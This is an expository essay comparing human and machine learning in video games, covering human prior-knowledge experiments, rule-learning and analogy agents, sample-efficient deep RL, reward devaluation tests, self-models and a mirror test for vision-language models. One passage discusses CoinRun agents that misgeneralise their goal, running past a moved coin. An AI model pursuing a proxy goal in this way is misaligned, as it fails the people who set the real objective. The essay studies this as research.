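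Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded how quickly people improve at four games. They chose Frostbite and Venture, in which people outscore a fully trained Double DQN (DDQN, an improved version of DQN), and Amidar and Stargunner, in which DDQN outscores people. The players were recruited online, had never played their game before, and were told only the controls.

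Players did better than random play within the first minute. In all four games, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN reaches after 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reaches after 920 hours. Within 15 minutes, they reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester in every game except Amidar.

The comparison with the tester probably makes the beginners look better than they were. The learning curves show the best score each player had reached so far, which can only rise, while the tester's figure is an average over 20 episodes. The people in the HackAtari study averaged 1,373 points in Frostbite after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, about a third of the tester's 4,335. Most beginners are probably well short of professional level after 15 minutes, but they are still far ahead of an agent with the same amount of practice.

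To find out what helps people learn so fast, Tsividis and colleagues had further groups play Frostbite under different conditions. In this game, the player must build an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, then get inside before time runs out. One group played with the animals blurred beyond recognition. Another first watched a video of a good player for 86 seconds, and a third first read the original instruction manual. The table gives their scores in the first episode.

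| Condition | Players | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched a video | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Without help, players took about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. Those who watched the video might have copied what they saw, but those who read the manual must have worked out how to play from a description of the rules. DDQN can't use either kind of help, because it learns only from the frames and score of its own games.

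### A new goal in a familiar game

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) had already used Frostbite as a challenge problem. DQN had played the game for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the tester's two hours of practice, and scored less than 10% as much as the tester. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but they also learned slowly. One of them scored 46% after 231 hours and less than 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. In an informal trial, two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and then beat the tester's average score within 20 minutes of practice.

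Lake and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't depend on speed. A person who can play Frostbite can switch at once to a new goal, such as:

- getting the lowest possible score;
- beating a friend, but only just;
- collecting as many fish as possible;
- touching every ice floe exactly once;
- finishing each level at the last possible moment.

They predicted that DQN would need retraining for goals like these. They did not test this, but it follows from what DQN stores. Suppose the new goal is to finish as close as possible to 1,000 points without going over. DQN's value for an action combines all later rewards, so it doesn't show how many points the next jump will earn, and clipped rewards hide the difference between a gain of 10 points and one of 100. An agent that could predict the result of each jump could keep its predictions and change only the result it was looking for.

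Lake and colleagues argued that people can do this because they learn by building models of how things work. They named several ingredients that most learning systems of the time lacked:

- *Intuitive physics.* Infants already expect objects to persist, to be solid and to move along continuous paths.
- *Intuitive psychology.* People expect others to have goals. Someone who watches an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite can infer that birds are dangerous without ever touching one.
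- *Compositionality.* People build new ideas from familiar parts, so a level with more birds and fewer floes is a rearrangement of things they know.
- *Causality.* People represent what produces an event, for example that stepping on a floe changes its colour and adds a piece to the igloo.
- *Learning-to-learn.* Experience with earlier tasks makes related tasks quicker to learn.

They took no position on whether these abilities are innate or learned. They also thought people combine planning, which is flexible but slow, with fast model-free responses.

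### What people know before they start

A reviewer of the Frostbite article objected that people and DQN are not really doing the same task, since people bring years of relevant experience and DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines meant to learn like people must also be able to draw on prior knowledge. That is a reasonable defence of their research programme, but it means we can't tell from the learning curves alone whether DQN learns slowly because its learning method is poor or because it starts with so little knowledge.

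Researchers can estimate how much prior knowledge helps people play a game by changing the game so that the knowledge no longer applies. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then changed how things looked without changing the layout, the rules or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

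| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Textured background that hides what can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
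| All these cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

With the original pictures, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did, so people had been using the pictures to guess what they had to do. The single changes that hurt performance most were hiding which things were objects and making similar things look different. People therefore seem to depend less on knowing that keys open doors than on the broader assumptions that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

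With all the cues hidden, people took about 11 times as long and wandered almost at random. This figure may be too low, because many people gave up before finishing, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to keep players. Even with the cues hidden, players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key usually moves left. Rotating the game so that gravity pulled sideways raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

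People might have learned the altered versions more slowly because they were harder to see. Dubey and colleagues tested this by training an agent with a curiosity bonus. They used a smaller game because the full one was too difficult for the agent. Hiding the objects, their meaning or what could be climbed made no significant difference to the agent. It took almost twice as long when similar things looked different, probably because its convolutional filters respond the same way to a pattern wherever it appears. Visual complexity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the human slowdown, although the results include only training runs that succeeded.

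In a small game of this kind, people needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with uninformative textures. The agent needed about 4 million in both versions. Removing the meaning of the pictures roughly doubled the number of presses people needed, but the agent still needed about 600 times as many. People's remaining advantage could come from knowledge that the textures did not hide, a better way of learning, or both.

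Hiding the animals' identity had no detectable effect in the blurred version of Frostbite, but that does not necessarily contradict these results. The blurred animals were still visible as separate objects, and the water, floes and igloo remained recognisable. The confidence intervals were also wide enough that a substantial effect could have gone undetected. And knowing what a bird is helps little in Frostbite, where the birds, unlike real ones, can push a man along, whereas a player who recognises the key and door in the other game can work out most of what to do.

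Prior knowledge can also hurt. Dubey and colleagues made a game with a princess in plain view and rewards hidden in the empty space around her. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

### Learning the rules of a game

If people learn games quickly because they know about objects and causes, a program with this knowledge should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a program, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA).

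EMPA tries to work out the rules of a game in the Video Game Description Language, a simple programming language for Atari-like games. A description in this language states how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what counts as winning or losing. EMPA compares possible descriptions using Bayes' rule:

```
P(rules | what happened)  ∝  P(what happened | rules) × P(rules)
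```

The learner treats all sets of rules as equally likely at the start, so it favours those that make the observed events most probable. Suppose an object moves one square to the right on each of five turns. A rule that the object always moves right gives this a probability of 1. A rule that it stays put or moves in one of four directions at random gives it a probability of (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Five turns are therefore almost enough to choose between the two rules, if the learner is already considering both.

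To learn more, EMPA makes objects touch when it has not yet seen their kinds touch, because in these games, apart from ordinary movement, things change only through contact. To win, it simulates possible futures using the best rules it has learned so far. It gives itself extra reward for reaching subgoals, such as picking up a key, and for getting closer to them.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, most of them variations on 27 basic designs. Each game had four to six levels, and 20 people played it. They showed every object as a plain coloured block and assigned the colours at random, so people could not rely on recognising a key or a monster. Learning efficiency was:

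```
(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)
```

In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. An agent that completes all five levels in 1,000 steps, roughly what EMPA and the median person managed, scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished a third. Counting only those 250,000 steps, it scores 2/5 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1/1,600 of the first score.

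EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90 games, though that is a loose standard for a match. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less on 22. Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, did no better on average. But both deep-learning agents were still acting at random after 1,000 actions, by which point people had usually finished. Tsividis and colleagues did not regard these agents as serious models of human learning and used them only to measure how much built-in knowledge could help.

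EMPA starts with considerable knowledge. It receives a list of objects, their positions and their collisions instead of an image, and it already has the language the games were written in. With ten kinds of object, this language allows over 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, so EMPA still has much to learn, but it never has to invent a new kind of rule. It assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, which is true in these games but often false elsewhere. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well.

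EMPA's knowledge was not enough on its own. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random exploration, it failed badly in games that require several correct steps before the player can discover how to win. This supports the argument of Lake and colleagues that models matter partly because they help a learner decide what to try next. EMPA's design should also make it easy to give the program a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, but Tsividis and colleagues mention this only as a possible extension and did not test it.

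### From Breakout to Pong

EMPA learns each game separately, whereas DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy) carries what it has learned from one game to another. In *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) trained DORA on Breakout and tested it on Pong, where the paddle moves up and down instead of left and right.

1. A hand-built visual program treats any area enclosed by edges as an object and records its position, size and colour.
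2. DORA compares pairs of objects. Features that both objects share become about twice as active as the others, and a new unit learns to respond to them. A similar process detects which object has more of some quantity. From many comparisons, DORA learns roles such as "further right" and "further left".
3. It links matching roles into relations. "Ball, further right" and "paddle, further left" together mean that the ball is to the right of the paddle. Each role's unit fires just before the unit for the object that fills it, so the same units can also represent the paddle being to the right of the ball.
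4. DORA then uses Q-learning with an ordinary table, whose rows are relations instead of screens. It learns, for example, to move right when the ball is to the right of the paddle.

The table also describes actions as relations. Moving right means the paddle's new position is to the right of its old one, and moving up in Pong means the new position is above the old one. DORA matches these two actions because they have the same structure. From the rule "if the ball is to the right of the paddle, move right", it infers "if the ball is above the paddle, move up".

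DORA learned its relations from 250 games of random play without reward, then learned Breakout over 1,000 more. It played well in its first game of Pong. The researchers trained four deep networks on Breakout, and all four scored zero on transfer. Three of them received the output of the same visual program DORA used, so having objects in the input does not explain DORA's success. Its way of linking roles to objects seems to matter, because DORA could no longer transfer its skill to Pong when the researchers disrupted the timing of its units after it had learned Breakout.

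In another test, the deep networks learned Pong and then played Breakout very badly, while DORA returned to Breakout with little difficulty. This comparison is less informative because DORA had not trained on Pong, so it had learned nothing new that could have overwritten what it learned before.

Doumas and colleagues also ran a small study in which people played one game for 50 minutes and then the other for 10, and found transfer in both directions. An earlier version, *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (Doumas, Puebla and Martin, 2018), compared DORA with only two human beginners. The results support the claim that people carry skill between these games, but do not show that people do it by DORA's method.

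Of the systems discussed so far, DORA gives the clearest demonstration of structural abstraction between two games, because it reuses a relation between objects in a game that looks different and has different controls. However, the researchers simplified the problem considerably by supplying the visual program and telling DORA which relations were relevant, namely the horizontal position of the ball relative to the paddle and to its own previous position. They specified the relations because the table would otherwise have grown too large. Specifying the relations made it easy to find a rule that works in both games. The rule DORA carried into Pong could not depend on the opponent's paddle, because Breakout has no opponent. *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (2022) extends the work to versions of Breakout, Pong and Demon Attack that require a model to consider a growing number of possible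 relations.

Experience outside games can also help DORA learn them faster. In one experiment, it learned its relations from 300 pictures of simple shapes, without anyone writing them in by hand. It then needed 800 games to learn Breakout, compared with 1,250 when it started from nothing. People also learn new games faster because of prior experience, but their advantage is larger.

### Human-level scores in two hours

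Researchers in deep reinforcement learning found another way to narrow the gap. They still trained each network from scratch on pixels, but tried to make it learn more from each frame. A common test, Atari 100k, limits an agent to 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At four frames per decision, that is 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes of play, close to the two hours of practice that DeepMind's tester had.

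EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues presented in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), averaged about 190% of the human benchmark under this limit, with a median of about 110%. Like its predecessor MuZero, it plans with a learned model. MuZero's model learns mainly from rewards and the results of its own planning. EfficientZero also trains its model to predict the network's internal description of the next frames, so it can learn from every frame, even those without a reward.

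Planning turned out not to be essential. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that chooses actions from stored values, as DQN does. BBF uses a much larger network, trains on each stored experience many times, and periodically resets part of the network to limit the influence of early experience. It also learns to predict its own future internal descriptions, but it doesn't use these predictions to plan. Its average over the middle half of the results slightly exceeded the human benchmark. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 raised the mean to about 240%.

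These results largely answer the complaint about speed. An agent can match the tester's average score with about the same amount of practice, without years of experience with objects or a built-in theory of games. The 500-fold difference that Lake and colleagues described therefore applied to DQN and its early successors, not to deep reinforcement learning in general. BBF also shows that an agent can learn quickly even if it chooses actions without planning.

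People still learn faster at first, making clear progress within minutes. The averages also hide weak games, since a median of 110% means that half the games are at or below that level. The 26 games leave out Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, which are among the hardest to explore. Researchers developed these methods over years of testing on the same Atari games, so some knowledge of the games may have entered through the choice of network and settings. In Chollet's terms, that knowledge would count as a prior even though the network's weights start random.

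An agent trained on two hours of play still learns one game and is tested on that same game. We can't tell from its score whether it could do what DORA did in Pong, cope with changes to a game, or switch to one of the new goals in Frostbite. BBF has the same difficulty switching goals as DQN because it stores values for a single reward. EfficientZero has a model, but that model predicts rewards, values and internal descriptions that suit the original goal. Its training doesn't require it to identify an ice floe or keep track of which floes the player has touched.

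Policies trained inside the frozen models of DreamerV3 and STORM usually did worse than the original agents, even at the original goal. These models reconstruct whole frames, which might seem to make an agent better prepared for a new goal, because that goal could refer to anything on the screen.

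## Tests for goals and self-models

Giving an agent a new goal in Frostbite would also test the older objection that pixel-trained agents pursue a score without having goals of their own and act without any model of themselves. People use "goal" and "self" to mean many different things, so the objection is easier to test as four claims about what an agent with goals and a self-model would do.

- *It acts for an outcome.* If the outcome loses its worth, the agent stops working towards it.
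- *It can find what it controls.* When several similar figures are on the screen, it can pick out the one that responds to the joystick.
- *It can tell what it is able to do.* If its jump becomes shorter, and it has had a chance to notice, it stops trying to cross wide gaps.
- *It represents its own goals.* It can take up a new goal and change its plans to suit, without retraining.

An agent could pass some of these tests and fail others, and it wouldn't have to be conscious to pass any of them.

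### When the reward is no longer worth having

Animal psychologists have a test for the first claim, called the devaluation test. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, because if the bad pellets still arrived, the rat could learn to stop by trial and error. A rat that presses less from the start has presumably combined two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now bad. Rats usually press less after moderate training, but after much longer training they often keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

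Suppose a lever delivers a pellet worth 1 and a chain delivers sugar water worth 0.6 (both numbers are invented), and the pellets become worthless after training. By the end of training, a model-free learner that follows the Q-learning rule has stored those two numbers as the values of the two actions. A model-based learner has stored what each action produces and keeps a separate record of what each product is worth.

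| Learner | Value of lever | Value of chain | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses stored values | 1.0 | 0.6 | Lever |
| Predicts outcomes | 0 | 0.6 | Chain |

The stored value of the lever falls only when the learner presses it and gets nothing. If α is 0.1, each unrewarded press multiplies the value by 0.9, so it drops from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. The learner presses five times before the chain has the higher value. Over a long session the two learners would behave much alike, so the experimenter has to look at the first few choices.

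The model-based learner fits the psychologist Kenneth Craik's description of an organism that carries a "small scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and so can try out alternatives in its head. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* quotes the passage and also describes Dyna-Q, a program that combines the two kinds of learning. Dyna-Q learns a model from experience, then uses it to generate simulated experience from which it updates its stored values. If it had learned that eating a pellet was now worth nothing, it could simulate pressing the lever and finding a pellet, and so lower the lever's value before touching it again. Given time to run these simulations, it would pass the test even though it chooses from stored values. Passing is therefore evidence that a learner can combine the fact that the lever yields pellets with the fact that pellets are now worthless, but it doesn't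 show whether the learner does so at the moment of choice.

### Whether a game-playing agent would stop

An Atari version of the test must also give the trained network information about the change in reward. If the network kept playing as before without that information, the result would prove nothing.

In a hypothetical game, a corridor forks. A red gem lies three moves to the left and a blue gem five moves to the right, and each earns one point. If γ is 0.9, the value of going left at the fork is 0.9², or 0.81, and the value of going right is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent then spends some time in a separate room where red gems lie right beside it but picking one up earns nothing. Afterwards it returns to the fork.

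A Q-learner with a table goes left because training in the separate room didn't change its entries for the fork. DQN's choice is harder to predict. Training in the separate room also shifts its network's values at the fork, but not necessarily in the right direction. Experience replay may help. If the network has learned that the last step before a red gem is worth nothing, retraining on old moves along the corridor can lower the value of each earlier step in turn, back to the fork, without the agent going there. But the replay memory also holds old frames in which a red gem earned a point, and training on them reinforces the old value until newer frames replace them.

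So a DQN that keeps training might eventually pass, but one with fixed weights can't, because nothing that happens in the separate room can affect its later choices. The networks in the HackAtari experiments had fixed weights.

Planning does not solve the problem by itself. EfficientZero searches through future moves, but its model predicts rewards directly. With fixed weights, it would keep predicting a point for the red gem, and its search would efficiently find a route to it. An agent needs to keep its prediction of what will happen separate from its estimate of what that is worth. EMPA, the program that infers the rules of a game, does this by using one set of rules for what happens when objects touch and another for what counts as winning. This approach requires a good model, which somebody has to provide or the agent has to learn. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* points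 out that planning systems depend on fast and accurate simulations, which most modern video games can't provide at scale.

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied meets half of the usual definition of goal-directed behaviour. Its internal plan guides its moves, so it chooses actions because of where they lead. The definition also requires that the choice depend on the current value of the result. Bush and colleagues did not test this, since they altered the agent's route to a solved puzzle but never made solving the puzzle undesirable.

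The test could also settle whether the CoinRun agents that ran past a moved coin, a case of goal misgeneralisation, were trying to reach the end of the level or had only learned to run to the right. If an agent could learn in very short levels that touching the end wall now loses it a point, it should also stop heading for the wall in long levels if reaching the wall was its goal, but carry on if it only had a habit of running right.

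### Goals that an agent receives

Designers can make an agent more flexible by including the goal in its input. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* compared people with such agents in a navigation task. People mostly headed in the general direction of the goal, but near a landmark or the goal they relied on their memory of which place leads to which. The researchers then trained deep networks on many versions of the task, giving them only imprecise estimates of where the landmarks and goals were to imitate human memory. The networks' behaviour on completely new maps was qualitatively similar to people's.

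An agent like this can pursue a new destination without retraining, which DQN can't do. But its goal is always a place, whereas a person who knew the map could also decide to visit every landmark once or take the longest route home.

People choose goals as well as pursue them, but Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, complain that computational theories of learning often take goals as given. They review evidence that a person's goal shapes how they represent inputs, responses and outcomes, which correspond to the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. For example, a Frostbite player who switches from scoring points to touching every ice floe exactly once has to start tracking different things, so changing the goal changes more than the final step of the calculations.

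### Whether such systems are agents at all

Machine-learning researchers call any program that learns from reward an "agent", but that is only a convention. In cognitive science, "reinforcement learning" typically describes how animals learn to make choices, while in artificial intelligence it refers to a class of environments and algorithms, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning*. Philosophers also ask whether these programs really act or are only mechanisms that produce movements.

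Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agency requires control and that a system acquires control by learning. This argument favours systems like DQN, which has access to the joystick before training but gains control over the game only through practice. Deep Blue would fail Räz's condition however well it played, because it learned nothing. But he claims only that learning is necessary, so a program that learns might still lack something else that agency requires.

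The condition is open to doubt. If someone copies a trained network's weights onto a new computer, the copy plays exactly as well as the original, although it has never practised. If the copy is in control of the game, then a system can have control without having learned it. A defender of the condition could answer that the copy inherits the original's learning, but then it is unclear why the knowledge that programmers put into Deep Blue shouldn't count too.

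A common argument against saying that these systems have their own goals is that designers choose the reward. This is weaker than it sounds, because animals didn't choose to find food rewarding either. A harder objection to answer is that nothing in the game matters to the program. A rat that finds no food will starve, but a DQN that scores zero keeps running as before. Some people would say that a system with nothing at stake can't act, and others that it can act but has no interests of its own, and no experiment with a game will settle that disagreement.

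The devaluation test supports a distinction between degrees of agency. A system that repeats whatever earned reward in the past is an agent in a thin sense, because the consequences of its behaviour have shaped it. A system is an agent in a fuller sense if it gives up an action because the result is no longer worth having. It is then acting for a reason, at least in the ordinary meaning of that phrase. By this standard, a trained DQN with fixed weights is an agent only in the thin sense, and a planner that represents outcomes separately from their value is one in the fuller sense. People are usually agents in the fuller sense too, although someone who drives to their old office out of habit is behaving much like DQN.

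### Finding oneself on the screen

The second claim, that an agent can find what it controls, has a more direct test. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues define a minimal self as a representation of one's body in space and time, tagged as the thing taking the actions. This is much less than people usually mean by a self, but every agent still has to work out which body to tag. De Freitas and colleagues call this self-orienting.

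*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) tested self-orienting with several simple video games in which the player has to find out which of several candidates on the screen is "me" in order to play well. The 124 human players were nearly optimal at this. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms were far from optimal, even though they learn far more complicated games very well.

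In a made-up game, four identical squares move around a grid, and the player has to work out which one it controls. The arrow keys control one square, and the other three are decoys that each move one step in a random direction every turn. When the player presses "right", the player's square always moves right, and each decoy does so with a probability of 1/4. An ideal player rules out every square that moves in a direction other than the one pressed.

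```
chance that a given decoy still fits after n presses   =  (1/4)^n
chance that all three decoys have been ruled out       =  (1 − (1/4)^n)³
```

The second figure is 82% after two presses and 95% after three. A good player therefore wastes only a few moves before heading for the goal, relying on a record of which keys they pressed and how each square moved.

The original DQN would struggle with this game because its four input frames show three moves by each square but not the actions it took. It would have to infer its recent actions from the images. Ordinary Atari games never require this. In Pong, the agent's paddle is always on the same side of the screen, so a network can learn how to respond to a paddle in that place without learning that it controls the paddle. More practice at Pong strengthens this association but doesn't teach the network how to identify which of four squares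 it controls.

This makes the algorithms' poor results harder to interpret. A program with a longer memory that also receives its past actions might learn to find itself in such games. The weakness would then come from a common design, not from learning from reward in general. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that self-orienting lets people cope flexibly with new settings. That is plausible, but a difference between people and programs on these games can't by itself show that self-orienting explains their other differences.

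People locate their figure on the screen, and they apparently also treat its location partly as their own. In the experiments behind *The (Gami)fictional Ego-Center*, participants learned to associate a previously neutral human avatar with themselves. They then processed stimuli close to the avatar's perceived centre more efficiently, with an additional advantage for stimuli that were relevant to themselves. Across two studies, all but 13 participants showed this additional advantage in speed, errors or both.

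### Giving an agent its own location

Designers often spare their agents the task of finding the player's avatar in the image. *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) describes shifting the whole image, and padding it with black pixels, so that the avatar is always in the centre. Keys, doors and enemies then appear in positions relative to the avatar. A key two squares to its left is always in the same place in the image, so the agent doesn't have to learn separately what to do in each part of the room.

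*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) did something similar in a coin-collecting game. Its agents received an 88-by-88-pixel window that extended five cells in each direction from their avatar, because such views help reinforcement-learning agents generalise. People found this view confusing in pilot tests, so the researchers gave them a fixed picture of the room, in which they could find their moving avatar without help.

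When centring the image on the avatar improves play, this is evidence that information about the agent's own position is useful. But the designer has already identified the avatar for the centring software, so the agent doesn't have to find itself on the screen. It can play well from these images without representing the central figure as itself.

An alternative is to train a network to discover what the agent controls, which researchers call contingency awareness. One method uses an inverse model, which receives two successive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. In Breakout, the paddle's movement reveals the action and the state of the bricks usually doesn't, so the network learns to represent the paddle. Agent57 uses a version of this method from an earlier agent, Never Give Up. Part of its novelty bonus is based on comparing screens using features that an inverse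 model has learned, so the agent earns less for flickering backgrounds and more for reaching situations that its actions can bring about.

An inverse model can miss some effects of an agent's actions. If the avatar's movement already reveals the action, the network can predict the action without representing a box that the avatar pushed. *Õppimisagentide motiveerimine oma keskkonda kontrollima*, a University of Tartu thesis on motivating agents to control their environment, compared inverse-model agents with agents that use a network named CEN, which is meant to pick out the effects of the agent's actions. In an empty grid, the CEN agents explored evenly, while the inverse-model agents tended to stay near corners and walls. In a task with very sparse rewards, the CEN agents reached a maximum score of 5 and the inverse-model agents reached 1. These results come from small grid worlds, so they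 only hint at how the methods affect exploration and are weak evidence about Atari.

Designers add a signal for this kind of contingency awareness because it helps exploration. The signal brings an agent closer to a self-model in the sense that some of the agent's features now depend on what responds to its actions. Whether reward alone would produce a self-model is a separate question. In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues start from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that core consciousness arises when a self-model, informed by emotions and feelings, is integrated with a world model. They hypothesise that an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a virtual environment can develop such models.

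Any network that plays well has to represent where its avatar is, just as a Pong network represents the ball and both paddles, so decoding the avatar's position with a probe isn't enough to show that the network has a self-model. Researchers would also need to show that the network represents this figure differently because it responds to the agent's actions. They could, for example, hand control to another figure during the game and check whether the network then represents that figure the way it had represented the first.

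### Knowing what one can do

A value function already carries some information about the agent's abilities. The CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues examined, for example, estimated its own chance of completing a level. But that estimate applies only to the body the agent trained with. If someone halved the agent's jump height, a network with fixed weights and no memory would keep attempting the old jumps and could not register its failures.

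Some robots can do better because they learn a separate model of their own bodies. Such a robot moves its joints in many ways while a camera or other sensors record where its parts end up. It then fits a model that predicts its body's position from its motor commands, and uses that model to plan its movements. If a leg breaks, the predictions stop matching the sensor data. The robot can then collect new data, correct the model and plan how to reach the same goal with the body it now has.

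Such a robot clearly passes the third test because its designers gave it a body model to fit. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) reviews related work on robots that recognise themselves in mirrors. Engineers built those systems for that purpose, using methods such as a form of inner speech or matching the movements a robot senses in its joints with the movements it sees. The systems are good evidence that a machine can have a useful self-model, but they don't support the idea that one appears on its own when a system learns to maximise a score.

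An agent can also model the limits of its knowledge. Some curious agents contain a world model and a second network that predicts the world model's error. If the second network predicts an error of 0.01 for continuing to look at a wall and 0.5 for pushing a ball, the agent pushes the ball. As the world model learns how balls roll, the predicted error falls and the agent moves on to something else. The second network is a small self-model because it describes the agent's ignorance and affects what the agent does. This method can fail when something is inherently unpredictable. A screen of random static would keep producing large errors, so an agent that seeks out errors might watch it forever.

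### An agent outside its world

The theory behind all these systems does not specifically represent a self. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence keeps the agent separate from its environment. The environment can influence the agent only through observations and rewards, so it cannot damage or rewrite the agent. Atari games fit this assumption exactly, because no event in Breakout can alter DQN's weights.

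AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Hutter, is the clearest example. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but a computer could run every hypothesis it considers, so none of those hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. A robot that approximates AIXI might predict the path of a falling anvil very accurately and still have no way to represent that the anvil would stop its calculations.

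Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this problem embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. The agent is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and other parts of the world can change the agent. It also has to work out what would happen if it took some action, even though its choice is a physical event that its model should predict.

The standard theory of reinforcement learning leaves the agent's body and reasoning out of its model, which doesn't matter for a game on a screen. But a robot on a factory floor could need to protect its own hardware. The theory can handle some of that by treating the body as part of the environment and a breakdown as a state with no further reward, but it has no similar way to include the agent's reasoning.

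### Whether generality requires a self-model

Some tasks require an agent to have information about itself. In the game with four squares, two players might see identical screens while controlling different squares, so the right move for one is wrong for the other. An agent that chooses its moves from the current screen alone can only guess. To play well, an agent must keep a record of which square it controls and use it to choose its moves, and a record used this way is a self-model in the sense used here, however simple.

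This requirement comes from the task and needs no special theory. The game is also an ordinary computable environment, so Legg and Hutter's measure includes it along with all the others. An agent that could never find out which body it had would lose points in this game, but could still do very well in the many environments where its body never changes or where it has no body.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a stronger claim about a wider class of environments, which can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would do in hypothetical situations. The paper argues that an agent usually has to attend to whatever its rewards depend on, so an agent that does well on average across many such environments must reflect on itself. It proposes to estimate this ability numerically by running an agent through a series of these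 environments.

For example, a game might have two actions, left and right. Before giving each reward, the game runs a copy of the agent through the same history with every past reward replaced by zero. The agent earns a point if the copy makes the same choice and loses one if it doesn't. A simple Q-learner soon favours one side because of the rewards it has received. Its copy has received none, so it picks a side at random, and the two agree only half the time. To do better, the learner would have to choose as it would have chosen without its rewards.

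A program that always goes left would get a perfect score in this game without any reflection. The paper's argument concerns the average across many environments, some of which would penalize a program for always doing the same thing. No single game of this type can establish that a program reflects on itself.

The idea of an environment that simulates the player goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on what it expects the player to choose. Everyday cases arise whenever people guess what someone will do. A poker player, for example, does better by considering how their own habits look to an opponent. The Atari games contain nothing that simulates the player, so an agent could master all 57 without considering how others predict its behavior.

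Most of the evidence on games therefore fits the view that a self-model is useful in many tasks and necessary in some. The theorem that competence at many goals requires a world model doesn't prove that a self-model is always necessary, because the world model need not represent the agent as distinct from its surroundings. General intelligence will require some self-model if it includes controlling unfamiliar bodies and playing against opponents who anticipate the agent's actions, but not if it only means a high average score on fixed games.

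### Language models in front of a mirror

Language models raise a different problem because they can describe themselves fluently even when the description is false. Ziliotto and colleagues built a test in which a model must act on information about its own body. They gave control of a body in a simulated 3D room to eight vision-language models, which accept both images and text.

The model had to go to the cube that matched the colour of its own body. It could never see its body directly, so it could work out the colour only by using an unlabelled mirror in the room. At each step, it received a first-person image, a short history, some navigation data and its instructions. It could then move forwards or backwards, turn, or signal that it was finished. It also had to give a colour for its body or mark it as unknown.

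Four further versions changed the conditions. The first removed the mirror, and the second gave the model a false statement about its own colour. The third added one to six other agents, which could also appear in the mirror. The fourth used a cluttered room with a partly hidden mirror, and the model only had to name its own colour at the end, without choosing a cube. The table gives the percentage of correct final decisions.

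| Model | Clear mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other agents | Partly hidden mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| Gemma4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| Gemma4 31B | 57 | 5 | 33 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 10 | 33 | 38 | 19 |
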